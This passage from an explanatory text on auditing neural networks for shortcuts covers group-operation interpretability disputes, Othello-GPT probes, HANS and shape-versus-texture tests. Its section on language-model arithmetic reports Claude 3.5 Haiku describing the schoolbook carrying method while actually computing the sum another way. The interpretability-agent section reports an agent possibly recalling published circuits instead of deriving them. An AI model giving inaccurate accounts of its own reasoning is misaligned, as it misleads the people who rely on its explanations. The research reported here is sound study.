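If the two places match, the numbers cancel. Any positive total passes through the ReLU, so if the neuron is active, the card is certainly not in place 1. The ReLU sets negative totals to zero, so the network needs more neurons, for example with the signs reversed, to cover those cases. The 25 combinations of a card and a place are together enough to identify any permutation.

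### Why the evidence fitted both readings

Chughtai and colleagues had offered four pieces of evidence for matrix multiplication, and Stander and colleagues answered each of them.

| Evidence | Result in Chughtai and colleagues' main network | Stander and colleagues' answer |
|---|---|---|
| The scores follow the traces | Traces from two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores | Counting shared cosets gives scores that correlate with the traces |
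| The weights store the matrices | The same two representations explained nearly all of the input weights and 94% of the output weights | Weights that are constant on cosets also concentrate on a few representations; they found no stored matrices except for sign |
| The neurons compute the product's matrix | The matrix could be recovered from the neurons almost exactly | They found no matrix multiplication except for sign |
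| Removing the predicted parts ruins the network | Removing the standard matrix of the product raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55 | The neurons most concentrated on cosets are also the ones the network depends on |

The scores give the clearest example of why the readings were hard to separate. For the standard representation, the trace in step 3 equals the number of cards that *ab* and *c* send to the same place, minus one. A network can therefore produce the same pattern of scores without multiplying matrices, by only collecting evidence about where each card went.

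Something similar applies to the matrix in the neurons. The simplest matrix for a permutation of five cards is a five-by-five grid in which each entry is 1 if a particular card lands in a particular place and 0 otherwise. The coset neurons check the facts recorded in these 25 entries. The standard matrices contain the same information in a more compact form, so it isn't surprising that one can recover them from the neurons. Recovering them shows that the neurons contain the information, but not that the network obtained it by multiplying two other matrices.

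Chughtai and colleagues worked out how ReLU neurons could do the multiplication for one-dimensional representations such as sign, but not for higher-dimensional ones. In the neurons for the standard representation, the product's matrix explained 11.3% of the variance, while the matrices of the two inputs explained 76.7%. Removing the input matrices did no harm, so the 11.3% was evidently what mattered. But they understood the multiplication less well than any other step, and it was the step that would have distinguished the algorithm from its rivals.

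They also checked seven groups and two network designs, with four random seeds each, and found the same signs of the algorithm throughout. This is good evidence that the pattern is general, but it does little to show that the networks use matrix multiplication rather than cosets, because an algorithm based on cosets would produce most of the same signs.

Some of Stander and colleagues' observations do support the coset explanation. They found neurons whose inputs took only a handful of values, which the matrix algorithm does not require. The output weights of neurons that concentrated on the same coset had an average correlation of 81.4%, compared with −0.2% for neurons that shared a family of related subgroups, and often a representation, but not a coset.

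### Interventions with the same result in another network

Besides observing their networks, Stander and colleagues altered them to test predictions of the coset reading. For example, a coset neuron only has to distinguish zero from non-zero, but ReLU turns negative totals into zero. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which turns −4 into 4, should therefore help. When they made this change, the average loss fell from about two millionths to less than a trillionth. They called this a very strange property that the matrix algorithm does not predict.

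Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, repeated the interventions on networks that add numbers on a 53-hour clock. Because 53 is prime, this group's only subgroups are itself and the one containing only zero, so these networks can't be using the coset algorithm.

| Change to the network | Accuracy, five cards | Accuracy, 53-hour clock |
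|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the left and right input weights | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the signs on the left only | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs on both sides | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with an average of 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Every change had the same kind of effect in both networks. Wu and colleagues explain the effect of replacing ReLU with the absolute value using the identity ReLU(*x*) = (*x* + |*x*|)/2. In the circuits they found, the *x*/2 terms cancel in the sum over all neurons, so only |*x*|/2 affects the answer. Using the absolute value instead roughly doubles the useful signal, which makes a network that is already right more confident.

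The interventions were still worth doing, since a different result would have counted against the coset interpretation. But they could succeed even if that hypothesis was wrong, as a positive test can when the true rule is broader than the hypothesis. Stander and colleagues had compared their prediction with only one rival, and the clock networks showed that a third kind of algorithm would also pass.

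### The structure both had missed

Wu and colleagues found that the matrices in the weights have a geometric pattern. With three cards, one can picture it as an equilateral triangle with one corner for each card. Every permutation of the cards is a rotation or reflection that fits the triangle back onto itself with its corners rearranged. For the standard representation of five cards, the figure has five evenly spaced corners in four-dimensional space.

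Each neuron uses a pair of corners, *b* and *b*′, and a direction *a* that all the neurons in the circuit share. For a left permutation *x* and a right permutation *y*, its input is

*b*ᵀρ(*x*)*a* − *a*ᵀρ(*y*)*b*′.

The first term is the position along *a* of the corner that the reverse of *x* moves *b* to, and the second is the position along *a* of the corner that *y* moves *b*′ to. If *b* and *b*′ end up at the same corner, the terms cancel. This is the comparison in the card example, where the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 serve as the corners' positions.

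Both earlier observations follow from this. The neuron's inputs come from a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues noticed. They also take at most five values on each side, one per coset, because a permutation can only move a corner to another corner. Wu and colleagues proved that a function on the group has this structure exactly when it has both properties. The earlier papers each described individual neurons correctly, but neither explained how the neurons combine to produce the answer.

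The new account also explains a result that Chughtai and colleagues could not. S₅ has two representations with four-by-four matrices, and networks learned the standard one much more often than the other. The standard representation's smallest set of corners has five members, so a full circuit needs 25 neurons, one for each ordered pair. The other representation needs at least ten corners and therefore at least 100 neurons.

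### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues also needed to test their explanation in a way that did not favour it. They used *compact proofs*, a method from earlier work by Gross and others, in which a program uses the explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for the network.

The program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. It calculates the margin by which the right answer outscores the best wrong one in this network, then an upper limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the ideal ones. Wherever the margin is larger than that limit, the real network must be right. The program doesn't assume the explanation is correct, so a bad explanation can weaken the guarantee but can't make it false.

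Trying all 14,400 pairs of inputs would be simpler, so a proof is informative about the explanation only if it takes less work than that. In the idealised network, how strongly the scores favour an answer depends only on how that answer differs from the right one, so one pair of inputs can represent all the others.

| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy over 100 networks | Average time |
|---|---|---|
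| Trying every pair | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Corner explanation | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Coset explanation | 0% | not given |

The guarantee averaged 50.4%, but it was at least 95% for 45% of the networks and zero for about half. Wu and colleagues examined the failures and found that 45 of the 100 networks did not fit their explanation, for example because the direction *a* varied between neurons. All of these networks had both properties reported in the earlier papers, so without the failed proofs, researchers could easily have concluded that the corner explanation covered them too.

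Wu and colleagues report that they could get no useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. This is understandable for the matrix algorithm, which doesn't explain what the ReLU neurons do. The zero for cosets is weaker evidence than it looks, because Wu and colleagues had to turn an informal description into a program. They assumed the worst wherever the description lacked detail, and they acknowledge that some of these assumptions may have been too pessimistic. Even a good guarantee would not rule out another explanation that gives an equally good one.

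Theory has since supported part of the new structure. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that in a simplified version of training, each neuron almost surely ends up with a single representation, and that the neuron's matrices have rank one, the simplest possible form, as Wu and colleagues had observed. The proof covers networks that square their inputs instead of applying ReLU, and it relies on an approximation that holds while the scores are small. Cosets don't appear in the theorem, but it is a useful check on the earlier readings because proving it didn't require anyone to recognise a familiar pattern in a trained network.

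### What the dispute can show about expectations

The papers document rival readings of similar networks but contain little about what the researchers expected beforehand, so they don't show that mathematicians saw their favourite theory in the weights. Chughtai and colleagues thank two people for a conversation at a party that started the project, and credit one of them with the core idea of the algorithm. They also say that most of their tests mirrored those in the earlier work on clock arithmetic. These details suggest where the hypothesis came from, but don't show whether it influenced how they interpreted the results. Stander and colleagues also noticed the representations first, and came to cosets only after further work.

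A mathematically natural algorithm is also not quite the same as a designer's intention. The designers of these networks wanted correct products, and every algorithm under discussion computes them. The case is still relevant to the assumption that a network learned the intended rule, because here too an investigator can find every sign that an explanation predicts yet overlook a rival hypothesis.

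Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) open *Evaluating Explanations* with this dispute and call the two mechanisms "mutually inconsistent". That seems too strong, since Wu and colleagues, including Jaburi, had found both sets of observations correct but incomplete. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue more broadly that without agreed criteria, researchers can only suspend judgement or follow their own preferences. They consider compact proofs a promising remedy, though the evidence so far comes from networks small enough that one can also test every input.

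### "Mine" and "theirs" in Othello

A wrong expectation can also lead investigators to miss something simple. Othello-GPT is a small language model trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Researchers wanted to know whether it computed the board position from the moves, since it was never shown a board. They trained *probes*, small classifiers that read a property from a network's activations, to predict whether each square was black, white or empty.

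*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that this is how most people would picture the board. Probes that could combine the activations in complicated ways succeeded. Their error rate was 1.7%, compared with 26.2% on an untrained model, according to *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025). Linear probes, which can only take a weighted sum of the activations, did poorly. The original researchers concluded that the model represented the board non-linearly.

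In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg then changed the labels. They trained linear probes to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), and these worked very well. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) repeats the comparison and shows how much the labels matter.

| Labels | Linear probe | Non-linear probe |
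|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | 74.5% | 89.2% |
| Mine, theirs, empty | 98.6% | 98.5% |

The model has to predict legal moves for both sides, and it can use the same procedure on every turn if it keeps track of "mine" and "theirs". Black is "mine" on odd-numbered moves and "theirs" on even-numbered ones, so a probe for colour has to combine ownership with whose turn it is. The complicated probes could do this but a weighted sum can't, which made the model's representation look more complicated than it was.

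Even the 74.5% figure is less impressive than it sounds. In Othello, a move flips the opponent's discs that it traps. *How High Is 0.6?* calculates how well one could predict the board without working out these flips, and the linear probe for colour scored below that baseline. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" achieved 92% of the possible improvement over the baseline.

The model did track the board, as the early researchers thought, and they were wrong only about the form of the representation. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) recounts that later researchers also changed the activations along the directions the new probes had found, and that this changed the model's behaviour. Without such a test, a successful probe shows only that the information is present, as with the matrices in the permutation networks. Researchers still had to think of "mine" and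 "theirs", because a probe can only find the categories that its training labels contain.

### How language models add

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2024) found that several open language models relied on many rules of thumb to do arithmetic. People naturally suppose that a model that adds two numbers correctly uses the method taught at school, adding the last digits first and carrying. In these models, many separate neurons instead each responded to a simple pattern, such as a result within a certain range or a number with a certain remainder, and raised the scores of the answers that fitted. No single neuron was reliable, but together they accounted for most of the models' correct answers.

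In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku used two pathways to add 36 and 59. One estimated the size of the sum, the other determined that its last digit was 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method, including carrying the one. It had probably learned that explanation from people's accounts of how they add. An investigator who tested the schoolbook hypothesis by asking the model would have wrongly confirmed it.

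### Published explanations as an answer key

AI agents now do some of this reverse engineering, and one way to score them is to check whether they reach the same conclusions as human experts. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, tried this with an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1. They gave it the parts of six circuits from published studies, and it ran experiments to find out what each part did. Another model, GPT-5, compared its descriptions with those in the original papers. The agent did fairly well, but when they looked more closely, they found several reasons to distrust the scores.

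One problem was that the answer key may have been wrong in places. Many of the parts were attention heads, which determine the earlier words a language model draws on at each point. An earlier paper had described one head in the model Pythia-160M as a "previous-token" head, meaning that it draws mainly on the token (a word or part of a word) just before the current one. The agent did not consistently find this. When Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The label may still be accurate for the sentences that the original researchers studied, but it is doubtful as a general description, and an agent that reported its experiments accurately could have lost marks for disagreeing with it.

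Another problem was that Claude may have remembered published results instead of working them out from its experiments. The best-known of the six circuits completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". When Claude was asked about this circuit without running any experiments, it listed the circuit's heads and their roles. It had never mentioned recognising the task during the analysis, and most of its explanations did not use the original paper's terms. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of knowing the circuit.

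For other circuits, Claude could guess the algorithm. Given a task in which a model tracks which object is in which box, Claude proposed an algorithm much like the published one without running anything. An agent seems able to score well by describing a sensible way to do the task, so the scoring may reward assuming that a network uses the expected algorithm, which an audit should guard against.

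Haklay and colleagues tested how much the agent relied on memory by mixing its experimental results with scrambled ones. Its scores fell substantially once scrambled results made up more than 70% of the mixture. The scrambling should have made little difference if the agent had relied on memory alone, so it was using the evidence. Below 70%, its scores hardly changed, either because memory helped or because the real pattern was still visible.

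They also tried a score that needs no answer key. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly affect the model, so this can test whether the heads an agent grouped together are interchangeable. The experts' groupings scored better than random ones on all five tasks tested. However, the score checks only the grouping, so an agent could group the heads perfectly and still describe their job wrongly.

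In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on 84 small networks trained to follow known programs. Each part's role is known from the program, and there was no famous paper from which the agent could recall the answer. The agent had to state a hypothesis about each part and then test it by intervening on the network. With the best of four underlying models, it chose the right type of role for 79% of the parts. A different model was best at describing the whole task, with 83% right. When the researchers removed the testing stage, accuracy on the whole task fell for all four models, with the largest drop from 83% to 69%.

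They also gave 31 of the networks to Claude Code, a general-purpose programming agent, without prescribing a procedure. It intervened on the network in 15 cases, only observed it in 12, and in the other 4 worked out the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the network. It was still as accurate as the structured agent at describing what the networks did, but worse at describing their individual parts.

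## Tests that set the intended cue against a named rival

An investigator who suspects a particular shortcut can often test for it without studying the network's weights. A *cue-conflict test* uses inputs on which the intended cue and a rival cue point to different answers, so the network's answer depends on which cue it follows. Pfungst tested Hans this way by deliberately moving his head at the wrong number. Because the disagreement rate *d* is 1 on cue-conflict inputs, a few dozen of them can be more informative than ten thousand ordinary ones.

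### Building the test

Take a network that reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first.

1. Name a rival rule that would also do well on ordinary data. For example, a network might answer "yes" whenever every word of the second sentence appears in the first.
2. Build inputs on which the two rules disagree. "The actor was paid by the judge" contains all the words of "The actor paid the judge", but the second sentence does not follow.
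3. Build similar inputs on which they agree. "The actor paid the judge" does follow from "The judge was paid by the actor". Without such pairs, a network that always answered "no" would seem to understand the sentences perfectly.
4. Write down what each rule would answer on both kinds of input, then run the network.
5. Compare its answers with both predictions, separately for each kind of input.

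The example comes from *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019), which introduced a test called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI, or natural language inference, Systems). The pairs about doctors and lawyers on which 100 copies of BERT varied so widely are from this test.

### Sentences that share their words

McCoy and colleagues had good reasons to suspect that the networks they studied relied on word overlap. The networks were trained on MNLI, a collection of nearly 393,000 sentence pairs. In 2,158 of these, the second sentence used only words from the first and followed from it, while in only 261 it used only words from the first and did not follow. A network that relied on overlap for such pairs would be wrong on about one training example in 1,500. About half of the 261 had "not" or a similar word in the first sentence only, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so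 a second shortcut based on negation could classify them correctly.

HANS tests three versions of the rival rule, each a special case of the one before. For each version, the researchers wrote ten sentence templates, five where the rule gives the right answer and five where it doesn't, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template. They chose the vocabulary so that every sentence would be plausible. Otherwise, a network could correctly answer a pair like "The student read the book" and "The book read the student" just by using the fact that books don't read.

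BERT scored 84% on the ordinary MNLI test. The table shows how often it was right on HANS.

| Rival rule | Pair on which the rule fails | Second sentence follows | Second sentence does not follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything made from the first sentence's words follows | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
| Any unbroken run of its words follows | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
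| Any complete grammatical unit in it follows | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

Three older networks also did badly on the pairs in the last column, getting 1% to 11% right. BERT averaged 55% over all six cells, which on its own would look like guessing. We can see that it nearly always answered "yes" only by comparing the two columns.

Ninety-five online participants also judged some of the pairs. They averaged 76%, well below the 92% that such participants had scored on MNLI in an earlier study, so the sentences were harder than usual. But the participants did about equally well whether the second sentence followed from the first (75%) or not (77%), so their mistakes did not come from the overlap rule. Three linguists who did not know the test averaged 97%.

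BERT did not always follow the overlap rule. It was never right when the two sentences swapped subject and object. But given "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced", it correctly classified "The doctor resigned" as not implied about half the time, though it never did so for "The lawyer danced". Word overlap is therefore a good but incomplete first description of BERT's rule on these sentences.

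McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 new pairs from the same templates to the training data, and BERT got nearly every HANS pair right. It might have learned the templates, so they repeated the training with some of them left out. BERT still got all the swapped subjects and objects right when it had not trained on any. But when they left out the passive pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, it got none of those right. In every passive pair still in the training data, the second sentence did not follow, and the researchers suggest that BERT had learned to answer "no" to any passive, which would be another shortcut.

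### Cats with elephant skin

Around 2018 many researchers believed that convolutional neural networks (CNNs) recognised objects in images by shape, combining edges into parts and parts into whole objects. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues tested this belief against the rival idea that the networks rely on surface texture. They first showed the networks silhouettes and line drawings, which have little or no texture. The networks did much worse than people, but perhaps only because their training had included no such pictures.

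The researchers therefore made pictures with both cues. They took 160 photographs of objects from 16 categories, such as cats, clocks and trucks, and 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin. They kept only pictures that all four networks under test had classified correctly. A program then repainted the objects in the textures to make 1,280 new pictures. Ten people saw each one briefly and clicked on one of 16 icons. The researchers told them that there was no right answer and didn't mention shape or texture in the instructions.

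People chose the shape in 95.9% of their answers that matched one of the two cues. ResNet-50 chose it in 22.1% of such answers, and the other three networks in 17.2% to 42.9%.

To find out whether the network's design or its training data was responsible, the researchers repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer helped to predict the category. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose the shape 81% of the time. It was less accurate on ordinary photographs (60.2%, compared with 76.1% for a network trained on them), but training on both kinds of picture and then on ordinary ones alone raised accuracy to 76.7%. The design evidently allowed the network to use shape, but training on ordinary photographs did little to encourage this.

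For a picture with a cat's shape and an elephant's skin, the possible patterns of answers support different conclusions.

| The network's answers | What they support | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly always "cat" | It goes by shape | Whether it could recognise the texture at all |
| Nearly always "elephant" | It goes by texture, or by something that came with it, such as colour | Whether the shape was still visible |
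| Some of each | It uses both cues | Whether it follows whichever is clearer |
| Mostly something else, such as "clock" | Neither rule explains its answers to these pictures | Whether it recognises either cue on its own |

The usual score does not show how often a network's answers fit neither shape nor texture. It is the number of shape answers divided by the number of shape and texture answers together. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a network with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%. Yet 90% of the first network's answers fit neither rule.

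A network's measured preference for shape over texture can depend on which categories it may choose from. When Kim and colleagues let convolutional networks choose among all of ImageNet's categories, an average of 4% of their answers to the original conflict pictures matched the shape and 21% matched the texture, so about three quarters matched neither. When they restricted the choice to a small set of categories, the averages were 20% and 30%. Calculated from these averages, shape's share of the matching answers rose from 16% to 40%, although the pictures were the same.

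### Results for newer models

HANS is still hard for a classifier trained in the ordinary way. In *UNMASK*, a 2026 study in which a language model proposes possible cues, an ordinary BERT scored 84.6% on MNLI but only 9.5% on the HANS overlap pairs where the second sentence does not follow from the first. Training that discounted the proposed cues raised the HANS score to 54.3%, though the result varied a lot between runs.

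BERT is now old and small, and researchers also use HANS with larger models, such as the MNLI-trained Llama-2-7B in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025). The best current chat models can prove open mathematical conjectures and would presumably find these sentences easy. A high score would still be weak evidence that they use no similar shortcuts, because HANS has been on the web since 2019 and they may have trained on it. Testing them properly would require new sentences, and probably a less obvious rival rule.

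With images, the result depends on the training. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) made a new set of conflict pictures from small photographs. Standard networks still relied mainly on texture, while networks trained with guidance from language relied much more on shape. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports a similar shift toward shape in networks whose training imitates how human vision develops. This finding is based on the usual score, so it depends on how well that score measures the use of shape.

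### Presuming a shortcut

Results like these can make researchers too ready to suspect a shortcut. In their 2020 paper on shortcut learning, Geirhos and colleagues recommend some suspicion as a matter of policy. They adapt a rule from the psychologist Lloyd Morgan, who worried about people reading human thoughts into animals. In a 1903 formulation of the rule, now known as Morgan's Canon, he advised against explaining an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process if a lower one explains it fairly well. Under the "Morgan's Canon for machine learning", researchers should not credit a network with a high-level ability, such as understanding a scene, when a shortcut, such as picking up a simple correlation, is an adequate explanation.

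The canon helps correct the same strategy assumption, and Geirhos and colleagues add that networks can certainly acquire high-level abilities. But applying the canon depends heavily on what counts as an "adequate" explanation. Word overlap explains BERT's failures on swapped subjects and objects but not its partial success with "if", which someone who stopped at the first simple explanation would have missed.

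A test can also make a network look less capable than it is. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) borrows a distinction from linguistics and developmental psychology between *competence*, which is what a system knows, and *performance*, which is what it does when tested. For example, babies watching a puppet show stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, which suggests they know that unsupported things fall. They still drop their toys, seemingly because they lack the motor control to act on that knowledge.

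A fairer test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, but that might only be because their vocal tracts aren't suited to speech. Researchers therefore taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, so chimpanzees and humans probably do differ in their ability to learn language.

One of Firestone's three suggestions for comparing people and networks more fairly is to give the network human limitations. The tiny changes that make networks misclassify a picture may leave people unaffected partly because the human eye cannot detect them. When researchers designed changes that had to fool networks whose input passed through a simulated retina, an altered picture of a cat looked like a dog to people too, at least at a glance.

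Another test is to give people the network's limitations. A network that labels a meaningless pattern a "crossword puzzle" has to choose one of its labels and cannot indicate that the picture only looks a bit like one. People who also have to pick one label choose the network's label more often than chance.

Another precaution when comparing people with networks is to adapt the task to each. An earlier study had found that people can recognise an aeroplane from a small patch of a photograph, but that their accuracy drops sharply if the patch gets slightly smaller. The accuracy of networks declined gradually, and the researchers concluded that people and networks recognise objects in fundamentally different ways. But they had chosen the patches by testing people. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, repeated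 the experiment with patches chosen by testing a network, and its accuracy dropped just as sharply. People and networks still needed different patches, but this is a much smaller difference than the earlier study claimed.

Firestone also points out that networks learned to rely on shape rather than texture once their training required it, so they had the capacity to do so. He adds that in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), blurring training pictures or distorting their colours had a similar effect. His example of a difference between people and networks that remains under fair testing is judging whether two shapes are the same. Nine convolutional networks of the time learned to tell whether one shape enclosed another, but stayed at or near chance on the same-or-different task.

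Performance is usually what matters to someone deciding whether to use a finished network. McCoy and colleagues think that BERT probably had information about subjects and objects, because it had done well on tests of grammatical agreement, but it still got every swapped pair wrong. Competence matters more in choosing a remedy, because a network that already has the information it needs may learn to use it from a modest number of extra examples. This seems to have happened with the swapped pairs.

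Researchers can also be unfair to a network by overestimating people. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, calls this *anthropofabulation*, which means judging other minds by an inflated idea of human performance. In some experiments, researchers tested children on a familiar adult's lap and chimpanzees with strangers behind a plastic screen, then attributed the difference in results to intelligence. Buckner makes a similar point about the complaint that networks need far more examples than people. An infant who spends ten minutes with a new toy sees it from many angles and may replay the experience in sleep, so he thinks those ten minutes might fairly count as tens of thousands of examples rather than one.

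McCoy and colleagues tested people on HANS as well as networks. Without the human results, a reader might assume that people would score 100% and treat every error by a network as a sign of a shortcut. McCoy and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic". When asked whether Jerry had played the violin, some said yes, which is much like relying on the run of words "Jerry played the violin".

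Buckner recommends Morgan's Canon as a check on the tendency to see human thought everywhere, but argues that the opposite bias needs correcting too. He also says that answering the critics of neural networks does not prove that networks think like people. For an audit, this means treating "it learned a shortcut" as another hypothesis that could be wrong, as the claim that image networks rely on texture illustrates.

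### Whether networks go by texture

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three objections to the original test with conflict pictures. The repainting carried over colour and pieces of outline along with the texture, so a network that answered "elephant" might have been using any of these. The texture covered the background as well as the object, so it took up more of the picture than the shape did. Finally, people answered by clicking silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to think about shape.

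*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) provides direct evidence for the second objection. It removed the texture from the background and left it on the object. This raised the shape scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on repainted pictures had raised scores on the original test. The networks had not changed, so a higher score need not mean that a network has become better at using shape.

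Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time, rather than making two compete, and measured how much accuracy the network lost. They cut pictures into a grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt shape, smoothed fine detail to reduce texture, and removed colour. A grid of nine pieces mainly disrupts the overall outline, and a grid of 36 also breaks up smaller parts. They tested 20 people and a range of networks on 800 photographs in 16 categories. The table gives the share of original accuracy that each kept.

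| Viewer | Nine pieces shuffled | 36 pieces shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ViT, a newer design | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

They conclude that ordinary convolutional networks rely mainly on *local shape* (the shapes of small parts) rather than texture. Better training reduces this reliance considerably, and CLIP comes closest to people.

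The columns are hard to compare because the changes were not equally strong. By the researchers' measurements, smoothing the pictures left about half of the texture, while cutting them into 36 pieces and shuffling the pieces left less than a fifth of the shape. A network that relied equally on both cues would therefore lose more accuracy from the shuffling. Cutting up a picture also creates false edges, which may reduce accuracy independently of the lost shape. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their changes cannot isolate one cue completely and may introduce artefacts.

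The two sides also define "texture" differently, so part of their dispute is about what to call the cue. In the original paper, Geirhos and colleagues define a texture as a region whose statistics are much the same throughout, so a picture filled with bottles counts as one even though each bottle has a shape. Burgert and colleagues would class the outline of each bottle as local shape. Geirhos and colleagues claimed that networks use local textures instead of the object's overall shape, but a network that relied on small parts anywhere in the picture might be described as using either local texture or local shape.

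A conflict test shows which cue a network follows when two point to different answers, while a suppression test shows how much its performance drops when a cue is weakened. A network might follow a vivid texture over shape in a conflict picture, yet still do well when texture is removed from an ordinary photograph, where both cues indicate the same answer.

Kim and colleagues criticise both approaches and propose new pictures that show the two cues separately, with ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape and ten that they recognise mainly by texture. Both kinds of picture are much easier to recognise than the old ones. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, an ordinary ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 0.49 on the new pictures and 0.77 on the old ones. This is good evidence that the network can use shape and texture about equally well when each is clear. But because the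 cues never appear together, the result doesn't show which one the network would follow if they conflicted.

Kim and colleagues also found that the old score was misleading when they compressed several networks by storing their weights less precisely, as developers often do. With heavier compression, accuracy on ordinary pictures fell, yet the old score suggested an increasing preference for shape. The new pictures indicated that the networks were getting worse at using both cues. Because the old score is a ratio, it can rise even as shape recognition gets worse, if texture recognition gets worse faster.

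The first experiment found a real difference in how people and networks labelled the conflict pictures. The weak step was inferring that the network recognises objects by texture because it gave the label of the picture that supplied the texture. Someone following Morgan's Canon might have had little reason to question that step, since texture was already the less sophisticated explanation.

The claim has nevertheless been influential, and Ye and colleagues still list texture among the non-essential features in their 2026 survey. Whether texture is essential depends on the task. Burgert and colleagues found that removing texture reduced accuracy much more for networks that classify satellite and aerial images than for networks that classify everyday photographs. Fields and housing estates look like repeating patterns from above, so texture may well be part of the intended rule for satellite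 and aerial images.

### Rivals nobody has named

A cue-conflict test can only assess rivals that somebody has thought of. McCoy and colleagues got theirs from earlier studies, from counting examples in the training data, and from considering what each type of network could easily use. Their sentences were well suited to detecting word overlap but were not designed to detect a network that outputs "no" for every passive. The researchers noticed this possibility only because they had trained on some templates and tested on others. Tests that set shape against texture also could not identify local shape as a separate cue until somebody named it and tested it separately. Programs can now edit prompts automatically, but a person or program still has to choose which property to edit.

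Testing the wrong rival can also be falsely reassuring. Suppose an investigator suspected that the pneumonia detector was using the hospital's metal token. They might copy the token from Mount Sinai's scans onto NIH scans and check whether the predictions changed. But most regions of an NIH scan were enough on their own to identify its source. The network could have ignored the copied token and recognised the hospital from the rest of the image, and the investigator might then have concluded that it was using the lungs.

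## Audits that do not need the shortcut named in advance

In the example of the copied token, the investigator named the wrong cue and cleared a network that could recognise the hospital by other means. Some audits avoid this risk because nobody has to name a cue before running them. The simplest ones show that a network can get right answers without the evidence it is supposed to use, but they don't show what it uses instead. Others sort through a network's decisions, mistakes or activations and produce candidate rules for a person to review. The reviewer's expectations still influence the audit at that point, because the reviewer has to say what each candidate is and whether it matters.

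### Taking away the evidence

A *partial-input test* removes a part of the input needed to do the task properly, then checks whether a network can still do it. In natural language inference, for example, nobody can tell whether "The actor is not asleep" follows from another sentence without seeing the other sentence. If a network trained only on the second sentence of each pair still beats guessing on new pairs, the second sentences must contain clues to the labels.

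Researchers call this a hypothesis-only baseline, because the second sentence is known as the hypothesis. In 2018 several groups tried it and beat guessing by a wide margin on the standard collections, including MNLI, the source of the training pairs for the BERT networks that relied on word overlap. They could do this largely because of how people had made the pairs. Crowd workers read a first sentence and wrote one sentence that followed from it, one that contradicted it and one that did neither. An easy way to write a contradiction is to add a word such as "not" or "nobody", so these words became clues.

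The test needs only labelled data and a decision about what to remove, and it produces a single score. A high score shows that the data contain a shortcut that a network could learn. A network that receives both sentences might still ignore that shortcut, so a sensible next step is to test it on the pairs that the partial-input network got wrong. If its accuracy falls sharply on those pairs, it probably relies on some of the same clues.

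A low score on the hypothesis-only test doesn't rule out shortcuts that depend on both sentences. The word-overlap rule, the main shortcut that HANS exposed, compares the two sentences, so a network that sees only one of them can't use it. An auditor who relied on the hypothesis-only test would have missed that shortcut.

The choice of what to remove also depends on what the investigator considers proper evidence. To test a pneumonia detector, an investigator could black out the lungs and check whether the network still ranks the scans well. But if a disease also changes the outline of the heart, the network might do so for a good medical reason the investigator had not considered.

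### Knees, beans and beer

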